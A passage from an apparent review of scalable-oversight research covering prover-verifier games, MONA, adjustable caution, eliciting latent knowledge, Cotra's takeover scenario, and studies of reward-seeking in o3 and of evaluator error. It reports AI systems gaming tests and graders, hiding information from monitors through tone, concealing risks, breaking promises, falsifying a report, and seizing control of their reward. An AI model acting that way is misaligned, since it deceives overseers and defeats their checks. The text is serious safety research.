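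2. The prover received instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A new verifier learned from the new solutions, including the latest deceptions.

The aim was to achieve both completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it. An evaluator who rejects everything has perfect soundness and no completeness, so the practical question is how much completeness must be given up to reach a given level of soundness.

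By the end of training, contractors found the helpful prover's solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid the tax by using any method to find the answer and then writing a separate proof for people to read.

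The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced provers that were weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the provers performed well but were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused these failures. They suspected that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

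The researchers also attacked their verifiers with provers rewarded only for a high verifier score, whether or not the solution was correct. They counted an attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round, while those a hundredth of its size withstood every attack after the initial round. Rewarding only the verifier's score is the arrangement closest to naive human feedback, and in the successful attacks the prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

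The experiment measures the legibility tax under favourable conditions. The researchers trained both models using the correct answer to every problem, which developers facing a real knowledge gap often do not have. The contractors knew enough to check the primary-school maths but lacked the time.

### What foresight costs

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind develop a version of the refusal rule for tasks with several steps. They compare the strategies that people can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Aids for evaluators try to widen the light, whereas their method keeps the agent inside it.

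Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the whole course of events that follows a step, including results that no evaluator predicted. MONA counts only the step itself:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

Here $r^{I}_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$, and $r^{A}_t$ is the evaluator's forecast of how useful the step will be later, which must be made without seeing the outcome. An agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose usefulness the evaluator recognises in advance. The idea is close to the rule that Dai defended, and Farquhar and colleagues trace it to Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents".

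The researchers tested MONA on reward hacking that takes at least two coordinated steps. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, with the same feedback, it earned a lower measured reward but did much better on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests because the reward for writing tests did not depend on whether the code later passed them.

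In another experiment, on loan applications, the researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing an English applicant more sceptically than a Welsh one with identical finances. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without that information.

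Penalising reasoning that looks suspicious can teach a model to hide the reasoning instead of giving it up. The loan experiment, in which a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, does not prove this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding these mentions, and the model still conveyed the information through its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

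Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the evaluator's forecasts in a simple simulated world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could use a box to block a camera, then push in two and collect the reward twice. When the forecasts were perfect, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job properly, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. When the forecasts were noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well. Evaluators with poor foresight can therefore recover some performance by letting the agent look further ahead, but each extension makes cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without any cheating.

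The benefit depended on keeping real outcomes out of the evaluator's forecast. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the forecast with the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. This result illustrates, on a small scale, the problem Christiano raised with approving whatever has worked.

None of these experiments measures the loss of good strategies that Christiano worried about, because the strategies MONA excluded in them were all cheats. Farquhar and colleagues can only illustrate that loss with an example from outside their experiments. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible for an agent to learn, because no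 evaluator would have approved it in advance. The researchers do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose potential for harm they consider limited.

MONA also does not protect against misleading single answers. A convincing error in a medical reply takes only one step, so a one-step reward favours it just as ordinary training does. The researchers say this is why MONA cannot prevent sycophancy. They also say their programming model could still have cheated in one step by writing code that simply listed the expected answers.

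### Adjustable caution

Refusal does not have to be all or nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give an agent a safe fallback action and penalise other actions according to how much they concern a panel of overseers. The system picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \left| q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \right|$$

where $U$ is the agent's own score for the action, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is the fallback. The number $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. At zero the agent does what it likes, and at a high enough value it always takes the fallback. After each action the system adds $\eta(\ell - \alpha)$ to $\lambda$, where $\ell$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the developers will tolerate, and $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. With a tolerated rate of 5%, one harmful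 action raises the level of caution as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The authors prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run rate of harm does not exceed the tolerated rate, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The test used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten reviewers, all instances of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The minimal patch served as the fallback.

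| Policy | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerate 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerate 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Tolerate 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Full caution therefore gave up more than half of the problems that the agent could solve. Going from full caution to none solved 51 more problems but let through 165 planted flaws, more than three for each extra problem solved. Dropping caution is therefore worthwhile only if a flaw does less than about a third as much harm as a solution does good. The loss of solved problems under full caution is also partly a result of the experiment's design, because the minimal patches came from an agent that had one to four turns, while the thorough ones came from an agent that had nine to twelve.

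Caution lowered performance less in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical actions. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, always choosing the least objectionable action earned 35.0 points, while an unconstrained agent earned 54.0 and committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. An agent allowed a rate of up to 15% committed them at a rate of 12.7% and earned 55.5 points. Moderate caution did not measurably lower the score in this game, because ethical choices often led to high scores as well.

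The guarantee depends on assumptions that a knowledge gap can break. Overman and Bayati assume that someone observes the harm after each action. If those observations contain random errors that average to zero, their effect fades over time. If the observations can be consistently wrong by up to some amount, the guaranteed limit on harm permanently rises by that amount. Errors that convince the observer are consistent in this way. The overseers must also notice some difference between a harmful action and the fallback. If they score the two identically, the penalty is zero, and no value of $\lambda$ will stop an agent that prefers the harmful action. Finally, the fallback must be harmless. The minimal patches were harmless because the researchers designed them that way.

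### When refusal is worth its price

The case for refusal is strongest where harm cannot be undone. In the example of the 100 proposals, if each harm subtracts 10,000 points instead of 100, the break-even share of harmful proposals falls to about one in 2,000. Evaluators would need roughly 6,000 harmless trials in a row to be 95% confident that the real share was below that level, and a single failure would wipe out the gains from 2,000 good proposals. Trials cannot settle the matter without unacceptable risk, so a developer with no other source of assurance has good reason to refuse. Methods that control an average rate are little help here, and Overman and Bayati say that theirs is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

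Refusing a single plan is also easier to reverse than approving it. People can keep the accelerator design and build it once physicists understand the argument, but they cannot undo an accident. Christiano's word "permanently" applies to a policy of always refusing, and to plans that people will never understand. Refusing other plans delays their benefits, and the delay may be serious for a cancer treatment and trivial for a slightly better accelerator.

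Developers can also vary the rule according to what an action can affect. An unintelligible move in a game of Go can at worst lose the game, and a laboratory can test an unexplained drug candidate on cells before any patient takes it. But an unexplained change to the software that runs a power grid could cause a blackout. Limiting what a system can access is easier than testing whether the evaluator has understood everything, although someone must still judge which uses are dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues likewise base the choice on how much good and harm unfamiliar strategies could do.

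One developer would find it hard to sustain such a policy alone. If unintelligible plans are more profitable, a developer who refuses them will fall behind competitors who accept them, and the irreversible harm may happen anyway. Avoiding it would then require agreement among competitors, and Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he was very uncertain how feasible such agreements would be.

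## How approval can reward harmful strategies nobody sees, the argument from 2021 and its tests

Evaluators who refuse whatever puzzles them can still approve a harmful plan that looks ordinary. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), argued that training could lead a model towards such plans. Their shared argument has two premises and a conclusion:

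1. Some strategies open to a capable model win more approval than the best honest work, while doing harm that evaluators cannot detect.
2. Training makes a model more likely to use the strategies that win the most approval.
3. Training may therefore reinforce harmful strategies.

No step in the argument requires the model to intend to deceive, as OpenAI's robot hand illustrates. The conclusion is only a possibility, because the model must first find a harmful strategy or reach one by extending something milder it has already learned.

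The size of the hidden harm makes no difference to training. If an output brings a visible benefit $b$, a visible harm $v$ and a hidden harm $h$, approval follows $b - v$, while true quality is $b - v - h$. In one of Cotra's examples, an AI system could improve the daily efficiency of a company's supply chain, which managers notice, while making rare and very costly shortages more likely. Suppose one plan saves \$2 million a year at no risk. Another saves \$3 million by running down reserve stocks, but adds a 5% chance each year of a shortage that costs \$60 million. The second plan is worth nothing on average, yet evaluators who miss the risk will prefer it. Waiting for results may not correct them, since there is a 60% chance that ten years pass without a shortage.

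The model may not foresee the shortage, having learned only that low stocks go with high scores. It may foresee the shortage and ignore it, because the shortage doesn't affect its score. Or it may conceal the risk, because evaluators who noticed it would lower the score. All three cases earn the same approval, so training reinforces them equally, but they call for different remedies. Asking the model about the harm reveals nothing if the model never foresaw it, but might reveal a harm that it foresaw and ignored. A model that conceals the harm will also answer the question in whatever way it expects to earn approval. Both essays deal mainly with models that know about the harm.

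### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked. It describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A component called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so evaluators judge the predicted footage instead. The system learns to predict their judgements and searches for actions whose predicted footage they would like.

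Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a camera that no longer shows what is happening in the room. The evaluators see an untouched diamond either way and give the same score. But the predictor correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, so its calculations must include information about the tampering, which ARC calls latent knowledge.

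More cameras would help, but sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors. Christiano and colleagues thought it dangerous to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it, and preferred to ask the system whether the diamond was still there.

For this they added a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. Developers can train it only on cases where they know the answer, such as ones where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The direct translator reports, in human terms, what the predictor has calculated about the diamond. The human simulator estimates what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

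| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops the thief | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the footage gives no sign of this | No | Yes |

The training data contain the first two rows but not the third, where the answer matters most. If the labels include human mistakes, training even favours the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases in ways that another person could predict. The human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900 and is penalised for answering the other 100 correctly.

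An ordinary language model raises the same difficulty. When it answers a medical question, it may be reporting what it has learned about medicine or predicting what a person would accept. Evaluators can't tell which it is doing from the questions they can check.

### Better labels and their limits

ARC worked through the problem as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case that defeats it. The case has to be consistent and physically possible, but it need not be likely. So when the breaker succeeds, we learn that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but little about how often it would fail.

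One proposal was to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer happens to check three others and finds nothing. The operator labels the outcome correctly where the observer would get it wrong, so training penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, would also match the labels, and it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

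People could learn the missing physics with help from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest and useful. They objected that training can produce a system that predicts how proteins fold without giving any explanation a biologist could follow, and that a system that also explained its predictions might cost far more to train. The best-informed people a developer could afford would then still know less than the predictor, and a reporter could simulate those people.

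The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a plan to reward reporters for being sensitive to what actually happens. If two cases have identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Rewarding different answers does not by itself make them correct, though, and evaluators cannot tell from the footage which case is which. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC was still looking for a way to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

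### Cotra's scenario

Cotra asked what would happen if a company simply scaled up the methods already in use. Her imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, with rewards that depend largely on human judgement. She made three assumptions:

- Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, without stopping at a safe level.
- The training works, so that Alex can do scientific research and make creative long-term plans.
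- Magma makes sure that Alex behaves well in everyday situations, but takes only basic precautions against an attempt to seize control.

She chose these assumptions to show what further precautions would need to achieve, and did not claim that they were all true.

A model able to do AI research would know a lot about its own training. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Such a model could get more reward by "playing the training game", her term for making its behaviour look as good as possible and ignoring its developers' intentions where they conflict with reward. Her simplest case is an evaluator with a mistaken belief. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have earned more reward by keeping quiet.

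Other opportunities come from harms that people tend to underestimate. She mentions quick fixes that cause harm later, such as diet pills, and rare disasters, such as the housing crash behind the 2008 financial crisis. People are also slow to act on harm spread thinly over many victims, such as air pollution.

Cotra did not think these distortions would do much damage while Alex worked in a laboratory, since employees and politicians distort the truth in the same way. She worried about how Alex would apply the same strategy once Magma gave hundreds of thousands of its copies access to the outside world. Research would speed up until the people in charge were like someone from 1700 watching a fast-forwarded film of everything up to 2022. They would have to base rewards on crude measures, such as whether profits were rising. Eventually, she argued, a model trained to get high rewards would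 get the most by taking control of them, and a model with other goals would also achieve more of them without human control.

Overthrowing an evaluator is a much larger step from flattering one than any step in the three-part argument. The model would have to apply a general strategy in conditions it has never encountered, and succeed. Cotra thought this more likely than not under her assumptions, but she was not confident even in that conditional claim.

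### What correction selects for

When a company catches its model cheating, it can penalise the behaviour and train the model further. Cotra expected such corrections to remove most of the problems developers could see, including prejudiced speech and damaging accidents such as deleting a codebase. She also listed other measures, including better-informed evaluators, demands for explanations, and tests that tempt the model to misbehave. In her view, these measures change which behaviour earns the most reward but do not encourage honesty when dishonesty would score higher.

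Suppose honest work earns 5 points and undetected cheating earns 8. Checks catch careless cheating half the time and careful cheating 1% of the time, and each detection costs the model 10 points in place of the 8. Careless cheating then earns −1 on average, while careful cheating still earns 7.82. The formula for the optimised model from the first section, with $\beta = 1$, gives these shares:

| | Honest work | Careless cheating | Careful cheating |
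|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Trained without penalties | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Trained with penalties | 84% | 0.02% | 16% |

The penalties cut cheating from 69% of outputs to 16%. Cheating that the checks would catch falls much further, from 31% of outputs to about 0.2%, so developers who judged progress by what they caught would think they had almost solved the problem. But careful cheating more than doubles, and it makes up nearly all the cheating that remains.

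Approval can reward harmful strategies even when the model doesn't plan to avoid detection, because habits that evaluators happen to miss also survive training. Cotra made a stronger claim. She expected that punishing a premature attempt to seize control would teach a capable model to wait for an attempt that could succeed, after which nobody could punish it.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points reverses the result in the example, because careful cheating then averages −2.08 points and honest work scores higher. This is again Saunders's remedy of rare checks and heavy penalties, and it has the same weakness when a model learns only by trial and error. It also fails if the chance of detection is zero, however heavy the penalty.

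Cotra also foresaw that the argument would be hard to settle by observation. If a model passes more safety tests after each correction, one developer may conclude that it is becoming safe, and another that it is learning how to pass the tests.

### Whether a model pursues its reward

A week after Cotra's essay appeared, the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the idea that training makes a model want reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward as a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever calculations led to rewarded behaviour. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it will mostly have been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and pick it up. The robot doesn't need to think about reward for this to happen. Turner asks why training should produce and strengthen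 thoughts about reward any more than thoughts about the colour of the walls.

Turner used the example of evolution to argue against the common reply that selecting for models that get high reward must produce models that seek it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people do not generally care how many copies of their genes exist. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training might equally produce a robot that seeks red objects. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish also has a reason not to seize the button that controls its reward, since doing so would change what it cares about.

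The three-part argument still holds despite this objection. If writing convincing errors wins approval, reward will strengthen that habit even in a model that has never represented reward, just as Turner's account implies. His objection counts against the later part of Cotra's scenario, in which the model takes over its own reward because reward is its goal. She had allowed for models with other goals, and used the comparison with evolution herself, but if a model has other goals, it is less clear what they would be. She considered that Alex might come to care about helping people, but argued that training would give no special support to that goal, because a helpful model would also have had to play the training game to keep its rewards.

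Turner's claim also has limits. He expected models to place some value on reward, though not to make it their main aim. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to "model-free" algorithms, which reinforce behaviour directly. A system like the one in the vault works differently, because its designers built it to predict the results of possible actions and search for those that would win approval. Turner had also not yet analysed models first trained on large amounts of text, as language models are. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, records the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

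### Whether honesty is simpler

Training often favours the simpler of two solutions that score equally well. This might favour honest models. In the vault example, the direct translator only has to find information the predictor already has about the diamond, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people interpret what they see.

Christiano and colleagues considered this idea but found a case where it fails. Simulating a person doesn't get harder as the predictor becomes more powerful, but translation can. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents only atoms, or something people have no words for, the translation may take many steps. Suppose simulating a person takes 1,000 units of complexity and translation takes 50 for each layer between the predictor's concepts and ours. Honest translation is then simpler than simulating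 a person below 20 layers and more complex above 20.

They were more hopeful about favouring reporters that answer quickly. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator needs further computation. A carefully designed set of training cases might make this advantage decisive. Developers could also compare answers across many similar cases. If two break-ins are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it, its answers suggest that it may be a human simulator. A more sophisticated reporter might learn to keep its false answers consistent, but that would also take more computation.

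Cotra replied that it would be unwise to count on a training process being powerful enough to produce a model like Alex but too weak to find a dishonest strategy that consistently scored higher. Even if developers removed every situation in which dishonesty earned more reward, she argued, honesty would only earn the same reward as dishonesty. Her argument is persuasive where dishonesty does score higher. Where the two strategies score equally, the outcome may depend on which is easier to learn, and in 2022 neither side had measurements of that.

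### Whether harmful strategies are too rare

Training can reinforce only what a model does, and a model may never try a strategy too complicated for any evaluator to understand. If such a strategy would appear once in a billion attempts and training includes a million, the chance that it appears at all is about 0.1%. A strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 100 times. Training can therefore easily reinforce flattery or a confident tone even if an elaborate fraud never appears.

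Turner makes a related point about proofs that reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the highest reward, which assume that the agent explores thoroughly. A real agent that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself, so he sees no reason to expect real training to find every way of obtaining reward. The exact formula in the first section is similarly idealised, because it raises the probability of every high-scoring output, including ones that no actual training run would produce.

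A model might still reach a rare strategy in stages. If three changes each appear once in 1,000 attempts, all three would appear together by chance once in a billion. But if each change alone wins a little more approval, training can reinforce one and then build on it. In the MONA experiments, ordinary training taught models cheats that took two coordinated steps. Training can't build a strategy in stages this way if only the complete strategy wins more approval.

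The system in the vault can plan, so it doesn't have to practise tampering during training. Its search can find a plan it has never tried, and its predictor can work out the result. The rarity objection therefore barely applies to such a system, provided the search covers the harmful plan.

The objection is stronger for language models trained by RLHF, because they learn mostly from their own attempts. For these models, Cotra's argument depends on generalisation. Many small successes, such as telling evaluators what they already believe, would have to teach a model to work out what its evaluators will approve and do it. The model could then apply that approach to opportunities it had never seen. If training instead teaches only separate tricks, obscure strategies should remain rare.

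### Whether o3 came to follow its grader

No experiment can count harms that nobody can detect, but researchers can test the disputed step in the argument, which is whether training makes a model attend to what earns reward in general. Good behaviour doesn't settle this, because a model that follows its developers' wishes acts the same as one that follows its grader (the process that scores its outputs) as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

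In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the four versions was the model OpenAI released.

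The researchers trained two copies of a version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what each party preferred, and never showed a model acting on it. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with single quotation marks from the first copy, and $R_2$ the share from the second, the measure is

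$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests.

The team used three matters of coding style with no right answer, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another in pairs. EU law served as a control because it should have little bearing on style choices such as which quotation marks to use. The experiment required 36 trained copies of each version of o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the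 other two.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
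|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator, and the late version again responded much more strongly to its beliefs about the grader.

These results count against the view that reward leaves only habits tied to particular tasks. Turner had defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably gives up the task to get reward, rather than giving up reward to do the task. The late version came close to this. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise and left the task unfinished, against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. But the experiment doesn't show that it valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish that from following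 the grader as a means to something else.

They checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in which cheating on the tests earned reward. When the models chose between two ways of writing lists, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

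The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find the effect in a new model would be hard to interpret. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. If late versions simply absorbed such documents better, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have grown as well. The documents described an automatic code grader, and the o3 run was not a test of RLHF, so the finding supports Cotra's account of what reward can teach but does not show that human feedback teaches it.

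### Reward hacking that spread

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else models learn when training rewards cheating. They used invented documents before training a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. According to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that discovered ways to cheat went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, a term from earlier work in which training on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and to assert that people should be enslaved.

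MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF, which removed the misconduct from chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have thought the training had worked. Cotra feared this pattern, in which training against bad behaviour works only where evaluators look. The model may have been acting strategically, or what it learned from one kind of task may not have carried over to another. This result alone isn't enough to tell which, but either way approval in chats was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

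Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, retested the main finding outside Anthropic's training environment and released their code. They found some emergent misalignment, but at low rates. They also tried inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with what the developer asked for. Because the rates were low and the error bars fairly wide, they could conclude little about whether it helped. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still leave models behaving badly in other situations.

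*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another experiment, in which a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone but did not become broadly misaligned. It learned tricks suited to particular situations and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar tasks, but it generalised very little beyond seeking success or reward where this was fairly easy. The invented documents used by MacDiarmid and colleagues may partly explain why their results were different, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Reward reinforced cheating in all of these experiments, as the three-part argument predicts. How far the learned behaviour generalised varied between them, and Cotra's scenario requires it to generalise widely.

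## What evaluators miss, experiments and theory from 2022 to 2025

Researchers can count the errors that evaluators miss if someone else knows the right answers. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people judging summaries missed more than half of the critical errors (see the next section). Researchers have also studied which errors evaluators miss and whether training on feedback makes those errors harder to catch.

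### Assertive answers and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared the judgments of paid online workers with their own careful checks. They first studied which factors influence a general quality score. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of workers marked these texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing to answer. A separate group rated them from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

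Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. The workers also agreed less with one another about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which anyone can see without the work of checking facts.

To test whether workers were paying attention, the researchers included some answers written for a different request. Workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading properly. They also reported more factual errors in these answers, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

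In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found in their own check of 300 examples, and the gap was widest for authoritative answers. Workers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found that they contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. (These comparisons leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instructions.) Complicated language hardly changed the workers' estimates of factual errors, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complicated answers.

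Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raises the quality score, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality scores. They call the evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

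The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own labels. They were not specialists in every subject the texts covered, and they knew what they were testing. Their main advantage over the workers was probably that they were more careful. The experiment identifies a feature of writing that makes errors easier to miss and that training could reinforce, but it doesn't show whether a chemist would be as likely to miss a confidently stated mistake about chemistry.

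### A reading task and a programming task

Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. The evaluators spent a total of 150 hours on two tasks for which the researchers already had the correct answers.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, on average 34.

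Both models had about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B did the reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B the programming. Each first learned to imitate good examples, then went through reinforcement learning with one of these rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that predicted people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The verdicts came from an earlier study of debate between models.
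- For reading, in a separate run, a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programming, the automatic stand-in for human judgement described in the first section, which accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose it after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

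The researchers hired 35 freelancers for the reading task, all native English speakers and many of them teachers, writers or editors. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

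### More approval for the same accuracy

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the first column, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rates rose because wrong answers became more convincing, not because the model failed different questions.

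The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the earlier ones, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before, and writing slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading runs and for 90% of those judging programs, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. In the reading task, the evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. The programmers stayed more cautious and mostly reported 75% confidence in the wrong programs they accepted.

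The researchers also trained models on actual correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

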